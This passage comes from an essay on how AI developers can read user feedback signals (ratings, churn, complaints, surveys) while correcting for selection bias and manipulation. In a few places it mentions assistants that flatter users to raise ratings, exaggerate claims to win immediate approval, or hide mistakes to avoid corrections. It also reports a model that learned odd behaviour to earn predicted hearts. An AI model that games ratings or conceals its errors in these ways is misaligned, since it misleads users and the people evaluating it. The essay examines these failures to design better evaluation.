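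Public protest can put pressure on a company that ignores its complaint form, but protesters' influence depends on what the company needs from them. Frey and Schneider cite a revolt on the discussion site Reddit in which the volunteer moderators who run its communities acted together and forced out the chief executive. Reddit relied on their unpaid work. ChatGPT's users have no comparable role, so they can only threaten the company's revenue or reputation. Their protests brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers in August 2025 but did not stop its retirement six months later.

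### Organised campaigns and AI-written complaints

An organised campaign may be honest, since its members may all have the same real problem and have been unable to get an answer separately. But a campaign makes the number of complaints a poor guide to how many people are affected. It also invalidates Dai and colleagues' test. If organisers persuade a group to send ten times as many reports per fault as everyone else, then $b = 10$, and the group could have three times its expected share of reports while suffering less harm than average.

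Unrelated events can cause similar surges. Gans and colleagues left out three days in April 2014 because of a fake bomb threat against American Airlines and a pornographic image in a US Airways tweet, which they could do because both episodes were notorious. A surge of complaints about an AI model's politics might be harder to explain. A developer that removes every surge will also remove the first reports of a serious fault.

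AI-written complaints make the problem worse. A long, specific letter used to be decent evidence that somebody cared enough to write for an hour. Now one person can produce 1,000 such letters, each with a different story and style. Discarding complaints that look machine-written, the obvious defence, would also silence people who used an assistant because they find writing difficult or were writing in a second language.

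Checking a complaint's claims is safer than judging it by its prose. The developer can ask for the conversation in question, count accounts instead of messages, and try to reproduce the fault. If the assistant does book hotels in the wrong Portland, the complaint is valid whoever wrote it. These checks work less well for complaints about harassment or job losses, where there may be no conversation to inspect.

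The developer can estimate how common a view is by surveying a random sample of users. Imagine a product with a million users, 5,000 of whom join a campaign and send one complaint each. If 1,000 other people complain, the campaign accounts for 83% of the complaints. If the developer invites 1,000 random users to a survey, only about five will be campaigners. Even if all five reply and only a tenth of the others do, the campaigners will make up about 5% of the answers. Anthropic's 80,508 interviews don't have this protection, because people chose whether to accept an open invitation.

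The table compares complaints with the other signals. Its last row covers two kinds of manipulation: people sending misleading signals, and a product earning good signals without serving its users.

| | Exit | Thumbs | Corrections in conversation | Explicit complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly all users, but no one else | A small share of responses | Many conversations, though counts depend on the definition | Few users, but also people who don't use the product |
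| Cost to the user | Little on a free plan, more with stored history or attachment | One click | A sentence, which may also get a better answer | Minutes or hours, often with no reply |
| Delay | Days to a year | Seconds, usually before the outcome is known | Seconds to minutes | Any time, including after the outcome is known |
| Detail | None about the cause | Which response or conversation | What was wrong, if the user noticed | The fault, its consequence and a remedy |
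| Ease of manipulation | Costly to fake for paid plans, but boycotts distort it and habit hides problems | Easy to send in bulk, and flattery raises ratings | Takes more effort to fake, but an agent can avoid corrections by hiding its mistakes | Easy with AI-written text, unless the developer checks the facts |

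## Who stops sending signals, and how to correct for it

Exit, ratings, corrections and complaints can all leave out the same people. Suppose an assistant has become too ready to agree with its users. An accountant notices and cancels in March. A retired teacher finds it irritating but keeps using it, and has never rated a response. A nurse hears about the problem from a colleague and never signs up. The ratings the developer reviews for April include nothing from any of them.

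The developer has the accountant's history up to March and probably an email address. It can see how the teacher uses the assistant but not what she thinks of it. It knows nothing about the nurse, and only a survey of the general public could reach her.

Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. It arises when people who send a signal differ from those who don't, and collecting more of the same signal doesn't reduce it. Public protest has this weakness too, because the 381 accounts in Lai's study of #Keep4o belonged to people who still cared enough about ChatGPT to post about it.

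### When demanding users leave first

Hirschman feared that when quality falls, the customers who care most about it leave first. One of his examples was public schools. When a school gets worse, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who would have pressed hardest for improvement.

Whether this happens depends on the alternatives. Suppose each user values a point of quality at $w$ dollars a month and picks the assistant with the highest value minus price. The assistant they use now costs \$20 a month, and its quality falls from 8 to 7. One rival has a quality of 10 and costs \$80 a month, and another has a quality of 3 and is free.

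A user prefers the expensive rival if its extra quality is worth more to them than the extra \$60. This took a $w$ above 30 before the decline, but only above 20 afterwards. A user prefers the free assistant if the quality they would give up is worth less to them than \$20, which was true for a $w$ below 4 before the decline and below 5 afterwards. The decline therefore drives out demanding users with a $w$ between 20 and 30, and some undemanding users with a $w$ between 4 and 5.

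If the expensive rival didn't exist, the most demanding users would stay, because the only alternative would be worse. Hirschman argued that demanding customers leave early when a better, more expensive substitute is available. His argument can also fail when demanding users would lose the most by switching, for example if they would have to give up two years of stored instructions.

*Profit-Increasing Consumer Exit*, a theoretical paper about shrinking markets, assumes that the people least committed to a type of product leave first. In its model, companies can earn more after these fairly indifferent customers leave. An AI developer in this position would lose people who had never found much use for an assistant and keep its best critics.

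YipitData found that people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude were about five times as likely to keep only Claude as to keep only ChatGPT. This fits Hirschman's account if people who pay for two assistants care more than most about quality, which receipts can't confirm. A developer could check by comparing what users who left and users who stayed did before the decline. If those who left had corrected more errors and written more detailed comments, the developer has been losing its most useful critics.

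### How an average can rise because people left

Suppose 1,000 users all score a product 7 out of 10. After an update, 800 of them would score it 7.2 and 50 would still score it 7. The other 150 would score it 3, and they leave. The average among those who remain is

$$\frac{800 \times 7.2 + 50 \times 7}{850} \approx 7.19$$

whereas the average among the original users is

$$\frac{800 \times 7.2 + 50 \times 7 + 150 \times 3}{1000} = 6.56$$

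A survey of current users would show a small improvement, although the average user is 0.44 points worse off. The developer would notice that it had lost 15% of its users. But if one team tracks satisfaction and another tracks churn, the first might report a success and the second might blame a competitor.

An A/B test can go wrong in the same way. The two groups start out alike, but if people who dislike the new version quit, a survey at the end compares everyone in one group with only the satisfied users in the other. Medical researchers avoid this by counting every patient in their assigned group, including those who stopped treatment. A developer can do the same if it can survey the people who left.

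The loss also affects later decisions. The developer will test its next update on the 850 people who remain, most of whom liked the last one.

### How a badly served group can shrink

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on data from whoever is still using it. Its main example is a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with a minority accent. Some speakers with that accent stop using it, so the next version is trained on fewer recordings of the accent and may recognise it even less well.

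In their model, the number of users from group $k$ in the next round is

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the number now, $R_k$ is how badly the product serves the group on average, $\nu$ is the share who stay, which falls as $R_k$ rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The developer then retrains the model to do as well as possible on average across everyone who is left.

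One of their examples has two groups who want opposite things. For an assistant, these could be long and short answers. Suppose 600 users want long answers and 400 want short ones, and the assistant writes at one length for everybody. Put the ideal long answer at +1 and the ideal short one at −1, and measure dissatisfaction by the square of the distance from a user's ideal. Average dissatisfaction is lowest at 0.2, the average of the users' ideals. At that length, dissatisfaction is 0.64 for each user who wants long answers and 1.44 for each user who wants short ones.

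If the share who stay is $e^{-R}$, 53% of the first group and 24% of the second remain. After 100 newcomers of each kind join, the developer has 416 users who want long answers and 195 who want short ones. The majority's share has grown from 60% to 68%, so the next version writes longer answers, and a round later the share is 74%. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that in this example even an equal split would not last, because any small imbalance grows.

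The loop requires a conflict between the groups. If a change that helps one also helps the other, or hurts it only slightly, equal groups can remain equal. A modern assistant can avoid some conflicts by adapting to each user, such as by answering a Portuguese question in Portuguese, but its developer still has to decide how much Portuguese to include in the training data and which languages testers will check.

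The proposed remedy is to stop minimising the average. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example, meaning how badly the model did on it. Losses below a threshold $\eta$ count as zero, and the excess above it is squared, so the worst experiences count most. The developer doesn't have to know who belongs to which group, but it does have to assume how small the smallest group it wants to protect might be.

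Suppose 90% of users have a loss of 0.2 and 10% have a loss of 0.8. A change would lower the first group's loss to 0.15 and raise the second group's to 0.9. Ordinary training would favor this change because the average loss falls from 0.26 to 0.225. Training on the robust measure with $\eta = 0.5$ would penalize it because that measure rises from 0.009 to 0.016.

In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training usually began to fail one group after about 300 rounds, while the robust method stayed about 80% accurate. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and standard American English. Paid participants copied out ten tweets using one of the systems, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out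 of 5 and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the standard American English tweets.

This is weaker evidence about real departures. The researchers assigned the tweets, so participants weren't necessarily writing in their own dialect. The researchers also used what participants said they would do to simulate how the user base would change over time.

For an AI assistant, the method has two further limits. It can give extra weight to dissatisfied users only while they are still supplying data, so it does nothing for the 150 people who have already left. And a small group with very high losses may not deserve the extra weight. As Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can create examples that look like those of a badly served minority. The method could also give extra weight to people who give a thumbs-down to every refusal of a dangerous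 request.

### When users can go to a competitor

Later research has considered different reasons for leaving and included alternatives that people can switch to. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes services that people leave because of errors, such as speaker verification, from those they leave because they are rejected, such as lending. The distinction matters for assistants because equal error rates across groups won't keep a group that leaves over unnecessary refusals.

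*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), an overview of such models, describes some in which people leave with a fixed probability and others in which whether they leave depends on the quality of the last round of recommendations. Neither kind of model fits a subscriber who loses trust in an assistant in March but leaves only when an annual plan ends in December.

When users can choose among several services, a group may benefit from leaving one. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) gives the example of young people who spend less time on a social platform that misjudges their tastes and more on one that predicts them better. The first platform then has less reason to improve for young people, but they no longer depend on it.

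In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2021) simulated this kind of competition. Each user chose one of several models and was more likely to choose one that was right about them. Only the chosen model got that user's data. The models came to specialise without anyone planning it. Among eight models predicting people's incomes, one became better at predicting men's incomes and another women's. The better users were at choosing, the worse each model did on the population as a whole. Users as a group could still benefit from having a choice, but with too many competitors, each model had too little data to be accurate.

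AI assistants could specialise by manner as well as by accuracy. Suppose one company's assistant is flattering and another's is blunt, and users gradually move to the one they prefer. In surveys of current users, the first company would then find that people like warmth, and the second that they like candour. Both results would accurately describe each company's remaining users, but neither company should use them to predict what would win back the people who left. Sharma, McCain and colleagues similarly note that the rates in their study of Claude may not apply to other assistants, because differences between models attract different populations.

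### When some users rate more than others

People who stay can also distort the results if some rate much more often than others. Suppose 100,000 users each try one response from a new version. Group A makes up 90% of users and rates 0.5% of responses, while group B makes up 10% and rates 5%. The new version appeals to 70% of group A and 30% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
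| Users | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Ratings | 450 | 500 | 950 |
| Ratings in favour | 315 | 150 | 465 |

Only 49% of the ratings favour the new version (465 of 950), because a tenth of the users supplied more than half of them. To correct this, the developer weights each group by its share of users instead of its share of ratings:

$$0.9 \times 70\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 66\%$$

The developer would have rejected a version that two-thirds of its users prefer. Reweighting makes each rating from group A count ten times as much as one from group B, so the result depends mostly on 450 ratings and has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The developer also has to know which group each user belongs to, which is easy if group B is daily users and difficult if it is people going through a crisis.

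Reweighting fails when satisfaction itself affects who rates. Suppose that within each group, people who dislike the new version are twice as likely to rate it as people who like it. In group A, 70 satisfied people for every 30 dissatisfied ones would then produce ratings in the ratio 70 to 60, which is 54% in favour. In group B the figure would be 18%. Reweighting gives

$$0.9 \times 54\% + 0.1 \times 18\% \approx 50\%$$

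although the true figure is still 66%. The weights fix the balance between the groups, but the ratings inside each group are already skewed.

Satisfaction can affect ratings in online marketplaces in more than one way. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2021), in *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets?*, model eBay buyers as rating a purchase when its quality is much better or worse than they expected. An article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business emphasises that unhappy buyers may stay silent, because leaving negative feedback takes effort and at least one seller has sued a buyer over it.

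Users don't risk a lawsuit by giving an assistant a thumbs-down, so they may be less reluctant to criticise. But expectations probably affect their ratings too. Someone who was amazed in 2023 that an assistant could write a working spreadsheet formula now expects it, and may rate only the formulas that fail. The share of thumbs-up could then stay level or fall while the product improves.

Ratings from volunteers can still be useful. Hui and colleagues found that simple averages of ratings reflected buyers' reported experiences fairly well unless expectations were extreme, perhaps because unusually pleased and unusually disappointed buyers partly balanced each other out. A developer can't assume without checking that its own ratings balance this way. If only 0.1% of responses get a reaction, as with Meta AI's hearts, even a small difference in people's willingness to react can outweigh a real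 difference in quality.

### Which AI users give feedback

There is little public evidence about who rates AI assistants. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) say that research on how users experience feedback tools is scarce. They examined 32 products that ask for feedback on AI features and found that the options were often hard to find and unclearly worded. They also suggest that users' feedback may be more representative than trained annotators' feedback. That is true only if the users who find and understand the options resemble those who don't.

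Cooper and Zafiroglu's May 2023 survey of ChatGPT users provides some evidence about who gives feedback. Daily users were more likely to press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Respondents under 35, and those who often followed AI news, were more confident that they could judge such systems. These associations were weak, and the survey can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users rate, because the researchers looked for people who had given feedback.

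It also provides little evidence about language, because the respondents recruited through the survey site Prolific had to be fluent in English. Even so, language was one of the most common barriers among respondents who reported any. A developer could provide much more evidence by publishing, from its own records, the share of conversations that users rate in each language.

The problems that inexperienced users don't report may also be more serious. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of them experienced users from large technology companies and academic institutions. The five inexperienced users mainly wanted things like medical help, clothing recommendations and language practice. Five people are too few to represent novices in general. But if novices do ask more about their health and, as the survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu tentatively suggests, write fewer comments,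 then the complaints received will overrepresent programmers' problems with code and underrepresent patients' problems with medical answers.

The best recent evidence on vulnerability comes from conversations with Claude that users rated. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that signs of vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major life crisis, became substantially more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They offer three possible explanations. Users may have been in greater difficulty, though the researchers think a steady increase of that kind is unlikely. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. Or the mix of users who give ratings may have changed.

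Under the third explanation, the share of rated conversations that involve a vulnerable person can rise without any increase in the number of vulnerable users. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 rated conversations are about ordinary failures, such as broken code, and 100 involve a vulnerable person. If the model improves and ratings about ordinary failures fall by half while the other 100 remain, the vulnerable share rises from 10% to 18%.

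The researchers had to use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a shorter time. Any developer with a similar policy will have a long history only from people who rate. It could avoid this by measuring a random sample of conversations every month and storing only the totals. The researchers also took a random sample from one week in December 2025, in which about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Repeating that measurement would show whether the share among all users was rising too.

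Missing groups matter most when they want different things from the users who still send signals. Frik and colleagues cite a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries in which the ranking of 21 models varied between groups, and average scores hid the preferences of minorities.

### Putting limits on the missing answers

When a developer can't find out what silent users think, it can calculate how much their answers could change the result. In the departure example, the 850 remaining users average 7.19. The 150 leavers could have averaged anywhere on the scale, so if scores run from 1 to 10, the average for the original 1,000 must lie between 6.26 and 7.61. That range includes the old average of 7, so the developer can't yet tell whether the update helped. But the leavers would have to average at least 5.9 for the original users' average not to have fallen. That seems unlikely for people who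 have just left, unless many of them left for unrelated reasons.

Such bounds are useful only when fairly few answers are missing. In the rating example, 465 of 100,000 users said they liked the new version and 485 said they didn't. Without further assumptions, the true share in favour could be anywhere from 0.5% to 99.5%.

The developer can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much satisfied and dissatisfied users differ in their likelihood of rating. Suppose ratings are 70% favourable in group A and 30% in group B, and the developer is confident that within each group, satisfied users are at most twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied users, and vice versa. After reweighting, the true share in favour lies between 50% and 79%. The developer can publish the assumption with the result, so that anyone who thinks the imbalance could be fivefold can recalculate.

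### Asking a random sample and following up leavers

A developer can replace some of these assumptions with answers by inviting a random sample of users to rate the new version. This keeps heavy raters from dominating and limits the weight of an organised campaign. People can still ignore the invitation, so the share who reply matters more than the number. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people reply and 66% of them prefer the new version. Even if everyone who didn't reply prefers the old one, 53% of the whole sample still favour the new one. That is stronger evidence than 100,000 volunteered ratings from a product with 100 million users.

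The developer would probably have to keep the survey short, pay people and send reminders to get so many replies. It could also use the survey to check its ordinary ratings. If 66% of the random sample like the new version but only 50% of the reweighted ratings are positive, dissatisfied people are more likely to leave ratings, and the developer can estimate how much more likely.

A random sample corrects for who answers a survey, but not for bias in their answers. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer questioned people about a model they had just used. People were much more lenient when scoring the model than when talking about it, and their scores were only weakly related to the feelings they expressed. A survey should therefore include at least one open question, such as what the person did with the model's answer.

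Following up people who left can settle the departure example. Suppose the developer writes to 50 of the 150 leavers, chosen at random, and 30 reply with an average score of 3. If the other 20 would all have given it 1, the leavers' average is 2.2. If they would all have given it 10, the average is 5.8. Even that is below the 5.9 needed for the original users to be no worse off, so the update probably hurt them on average. (With only 50 people, chance could still move these figures by a few tenths of a point.)

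A questionnaire on the cancellation page is cheaper but misses people on the free plan who just stop coming. It also reaches subscribers while they are trying to leave, when many will tick the first reason on the list. A message a month later could get a considered judgement by asking what they use now and whether they are better off with it. The developer should not contact people who have deleted their accounts.

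People who never joined have no account, so a developer has to find them through a survey of the general public, like the one YouGov carried out for Anthropic, and ask why they stayed away. Their reasons may include problems that no current user would mention, such as an assistant that doesn't work with their screen reader.

### Estimating silence from repeated reports

Complaints raise a harder problem, because few reports from a group could mean few faults or many people who don't report them. City governments have the same problem with reports of fallen trees and potholes. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) separated these explanations by using repeated reports of the same problem.

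The first report of a fallen tree proves that the problem exists. From then until an inspector arrives, the city can count how many other people report it. If $M_i$ is the number of further reports about problem $i$, and the count runs from time $s_i$ to time $e_i$, the estimated reporting rate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_i M_i}{\sum_i (e_i-s_i)}$$

A problem's first report doesn't count toward the reporting rate, because the problem would not be in the records without it. Suppose one district has 100 problems, each open for 10 days after the first report, and residents send 50 further reports. That is 50 reports in 1,000 days, or one every 20 days, so a new problem there probably goes about 20 days before its first report. If a second district has the same number of problems, open for the same time, but its residents send 25 further reports, a new problem there probably goes about 40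 days.

Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version to reports about street trees in New York, adjusting for the type and seriousness of each problem. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition was first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Less visible damage to roots, sewers or pavements took 111 days to be reported in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. People reported problems faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates, more white residents and denser populations. Reporting also varied widely between neighbourhoods in Chicago, though some of the links with demographics differed.

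In New York, areas that reported tree problems faster had slightly fewer recorded problems per tree. If the city had treated low counts as a sign of underreporting, it would have looked for underreporting in the wrong areas.

The method requires people to report independently, so it would fail if they organised a campaign. It works best for public problems that many people can come across. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could also apply to software bugs. For an AI assistant, it would suit a fault that many users meet, such as a wrong date for a tax deadline, but not bad advice about one person's marriage, which nobody else can report.

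A developer would also need to adjust for group size, because a small group has fewer people who meet the fault and so sends fewer repeat reports. Suppose that after the first report of the wrong tax date, the developer searches its logs and finds that 20,000 other users got the same answer and 200 of them reported it. The 20,000 included 1,000 Portuguese speakers, two of whom reported it. Overall, one in 100 users reported the fault, but only one in 500 Portuguese speakers did.

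That would supply the number missing from Dai and colleagues' test for harm to a group, which is how readily the group reports problems compared with users in general. Here the ratio is 0.2. If Portuguese speakers are 10% of users and send 10% of the complaints about medical answers, nothing looks wrong. But if they report medical errors as rarely as they reported the tax date, they are suffering those errors at five times the average rate. The estimate rests on only two reports, so the developer would need to repeat it with other shared faults, including some medical ones, because a person who notices a wrong date may not notice a wrong dose.

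## Combining the signals for training and launch decisions

Even after a developer corrects each signal for the people it misses, the signals may disagree. Suppose the developer A/B tests two versions of its assistant. Four weeks later, it asks a random sample of users from each group whether they now think the assistant's answers were good for them.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that are thumbs-up | 82% | 76% |
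| Users still active after four weeks | 61% | 60% |
| Users who endorse the answers on reflection | 58% | 66% |

Version A does better on the two signals that developers usually have when they decide on a release, but Version B does better on considered judgement, which the survey measures. A developer that hadn't run the survey would release A without noticing the conflict.

Combining the three figures into one score doesn't settle the matter. With equal weights, B wins by 67.3 to 67.0. If considered judgement counts for 20% and the other two for 40% each, A wins by 68.8 to 67.6. A team that chooses the weights after seeing the results can get either answer, so it should make the main choices beforehand:

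1. State which sense of value is the target, and over what period.
2. At the end of that period, ask a random sample of users for their considered judgement, including people who have left.
3. Estimate how well ratings, retention and other cheap signals predict those answers for each kind of use.
4. Set limits on harm that better ratings or retention can't offset.
5. Decide which complaints will block a release.
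6. After training on any signal, survey a new sample and estimate the link again, because training may have broken it.

### Asking for considered judgement

How long a developer should wait before asking users for their judgement depends on the use. A programmer can tell by the next day whether code works, but a student can't judge an assistant's help with exam preparation until after the exam. If the developer asks everyone after a week, it will get considered judgements of code but little more than first impressions of advice about a marriage.

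The choice of question also matters, because "Were you satisfied?" invites people to repeat their original rating. The developer could instead remind them of the conversation, then ask what they did next, how it turned out and whether they would want the same kind of answer again. The developer should sample users rather than conversations, because sampling conversations would make someone with 300 of them 300 times as likely to be picked as someone with one.

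A survey like this produces far too few answers to train a model on directly. Its main use in training is to show where cheaper signals are reliable. Suppose the follow-ups produce these results:

| Kind of use | Endorsed later, after a thumbs-up | Endorsed later, after a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 88% | 35% |
| Health questions | 70% | 52% |
| Relationship advice | 61% | 57% |

The developer could then use thumbs ratings as a reward for code, but they would be almost useless for relationship advice. If it averaged across all uses, and most ratings were for code, it would wrongly conclude that thumbs ratings were reliable everywhere.

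### Inferring value from one trusted signal

A developer without follow-up answers can try to infer value from behaviour. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this for Twitter notifications, using data on millions of users. Opening a notification, replying to the tweet or watching its video didn't prove that a user valued the notification. The researchers treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and linked it to one signal they trusted, which they call an anchor. This was the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody presses on a notification they value.

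The simplest version of the method needs only one division. Suppose a chatbot developer uses thumbs-down as its anchor and assumes that half of all answers are worthless to the user. (Milli and colleagues also started from one half.) If 2% of answers get a thumbs-down, and all of those are worthless, then users give a thumbs-down to 4% of worthless answers. Now suppose that answers users copy get a thumbs-down only 1% of the time. Then

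$$P(\text{worthless} \mid \text{copied}) = \frac{P(\text{thumbs-down} \mid \text{copied})}{P(\text{thumbs-down} \mid \text{worthless})} = \frac{1\%}{4\%} = 25\%$$

so users value 75% of the answers they copy. The full method does this for combinations of behaviours, and a developer can train on the resulting probabilities.

The division works only if copying an answer doesn't itself make people more or less likely to rate it. A similar condition failed on Twitter. People often opened a notification before pressing "See less often", because they had to see the tweet to judge it. When the researchers left this connection out of their model, opening counted as a bad sign, and the estimated chance that a user valued a tweet they had clicked on was 32%, below the starting estimate of 50%. When they included it, the estimate rose to 65%. For tweets that users replied to, it rose from 57% to 93%.

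To make that correction, they compared notifications that Twitter's algorithm had chosen with notifications sent at random. They assumed that users valued half of the chosen ones and none of the random ones. A chatbot developer can't make an equivalent comparison, since it doesn't send people random answers.

The method also needs three conditions, and thumbs-down can fail all of them in a chatbot. First, the anchor must depend on value, whatever else the user did, but someone who never discovers an error has no reason to press thumbs-down. Second, pressing the anchor must not affect the other behaviours in the model, but someone who presses thumbs-down may then rewrite the question. Third, once a user has pressed the anchor, their earlier behaviour must provide no further information about value, but a thumbs-down from a programmer who has run the code is better evidence than one from a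 programmer who has only skimmed it.

Errors that users don't notice could do the most damage. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 4% of worthless answers about code but only 1% of worthless answers about medicine. If 40% of medical answers are worthless, 0.4% of all medical answers will get a thumbs-down. A developer that assumes the 4% rate applies everywhere will conclude that only 10% of medical answers are worthless.

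The assumption behind the anchor is also doubtful, because people sometimes give a thumbs-down to an honest answer that they later appreciate. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "Favorite" button as an anchor for a similar reason, since people also used it to bookmark tweets or end an exchange. Complaints that staff have confirmed would be a more trustworthy anchor for a chatbot, but they are rare. Milli and colleagues recommend checking inferred value against surveys, but they tested only whether their own results made sense, for example whether a reply was stronger evidence of value than a click.

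### Predicting later judgement from early results

Developers often have to decide on a release before users can give a considered judgement. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to estimate a long-term effect from early results by combining two sets of data. One comes from the experiment, where researchers know which version each person got and the early results, but not the long-term outcome. The other is older data that contain both early results and the long-term outcome. The researchers use the older data to predict the outcome $Y$ from early results $S$ and background characteristics $X$:

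$$\text{surrogate index} = E[Y \mid S, X]$$

They then calculate this index for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages for the two versions.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and predicted them using data from three other places in the state. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and public aid, they came close to the programme's actual effect over nine years. For employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than with the full nine years of results.

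The method makes three assumptions. People's assignment to a version must be random, at least among people with the same $X$. The early results must capture everything about the version that affects the outcome, which is called surrogacy. And the link between early results and the outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the older data.

Versions A and B show what can happen when surrogacy fails. Suppose older follow-ups suggest that endorsement rises by 0.3 points for each extra point of thumbs-up and by 0.5 for each extra point of retention. The index then predicts that B's endorsement will be lower than A's by

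$$0.3 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.3 \text{ points}$$

but in the survey it was 8 points higher. This could happen if B is more candid, because candour can improve users' later judgement while lowering their ratings. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. The developer couldn't detect it from the two sets of data alone, because neither contains both the version and the long-term outcome.

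Such reversals seem to be uncommon for ordinary product changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom didn't consider reversals a widespread problem. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

Changes to content quality are among the exceptions. Facebook turned off some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it was higher than the comparison group's.

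Chatbot developers shouldn't be too reassured by the Netflix figure, because flattery is more like clickbait than like a new menu. The workshop also focused mainly on business outcomes, such as the number of daily users after six months. Early use could predict that number very well and still be a poor guide to whether users are better off.

Some evidence suggests that an index can improve on raw early figures. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that estimates from an index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. A policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

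Developers still need some long experiments to check an index, and preferably to build it too. An index built from older data may overstate the influence of early use, because people with more free time may use a product more both now and later. Building the index from experiments avoids that problem, but Sigerson and colleagues point out that this requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components.

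"Exit and Voice" also describes how comparing results across experiments can mislead. If one group happens to contain more cheerful people, its thumbs ratings and its later endorsements will both be higher, so the two measures will seem linked even across tests of identical versions. To avoid this, the developer can split each test's users at random and measure the effect on thumbs ratings in one half and the effect on endorsement in the other.

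### Training on simulated hindsight

An index can help with a release decision, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each response. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), raters see a simulated outcome before they score a response. Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice.

A customer who rates a shopping assistant immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can make that guess more optimistic by exaggerating. In RLHS, the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating, even if the simulator is wrong about other things.

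Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try assistants trained with and without hindsight. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask the assistant about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. They rated the assistant straight away and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
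|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the assistant trained with hindsight. The training also had some effect beyond shopping. On a separate set of hallucination tests, the original model averaged 0.44, compared with 0.50 after training with hindsight and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

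The participants weren't spending their own money on a television they needed, and they learned the outcome within the same session. With personal advice, the simulator may predict the wrong outcome. If it predicts that furious emails win promotions, it will train the assistant to recommend them, even though it gives the assistant no reason to exaggerate. Developers should therefore start with purchases, bookings and code, and compare the simulated ratings with what real users say weeks later.

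### Limits and blocking complaints

If harm is just one part of a weighted score, enough approval can make up for it. A version that gives dangerous medical advice slightly more often could still win by being more charming. Limits rule this out. The developer chooses the version with the highest expected endorsement, but only from those that satisfy

$$h_k \le c_k \quad \text{for every harm } k$$

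where $h_k$ is how often the version causes a given harm and $c_k$ is the most the developer will accept.

In training, Meta added predicted hearts to its other rewards with fixed weights, and its model learned to say goodbye for no reason. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also scores high on helpfulness. For release decisions, they recommend combining predicted hearts with separate checks on helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety.

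These checks should use measures that flattery can't improve. For example, OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on rubrics for evaluating complex conversations. The developer also needs enough test cases. If testers run 3,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis and find no serious failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The developer should release a version only with good evidence that its failure rate is below the limit.

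Complaints need a separate rule because a single one can reveal a fault serious enough to stop a release. The developer might decide in advance that one confirmed case of the model encouraging self-harm will block a version, and that ten confirmed reports of the same booking error will pause it until engineers find the cause. Complaints about tone might lead to a review without delaying the release. Since staff must confirm each case, an organised campaign can't block a release just by sending many complaints.

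The rule should also cover doubts from expert testers. OpenAI has said it will block launches over such doubts even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could give feedback before some launches. These users may find faults early, but because they volunteered, their approval is weak evidence of what other users will think.

### Checking again after training

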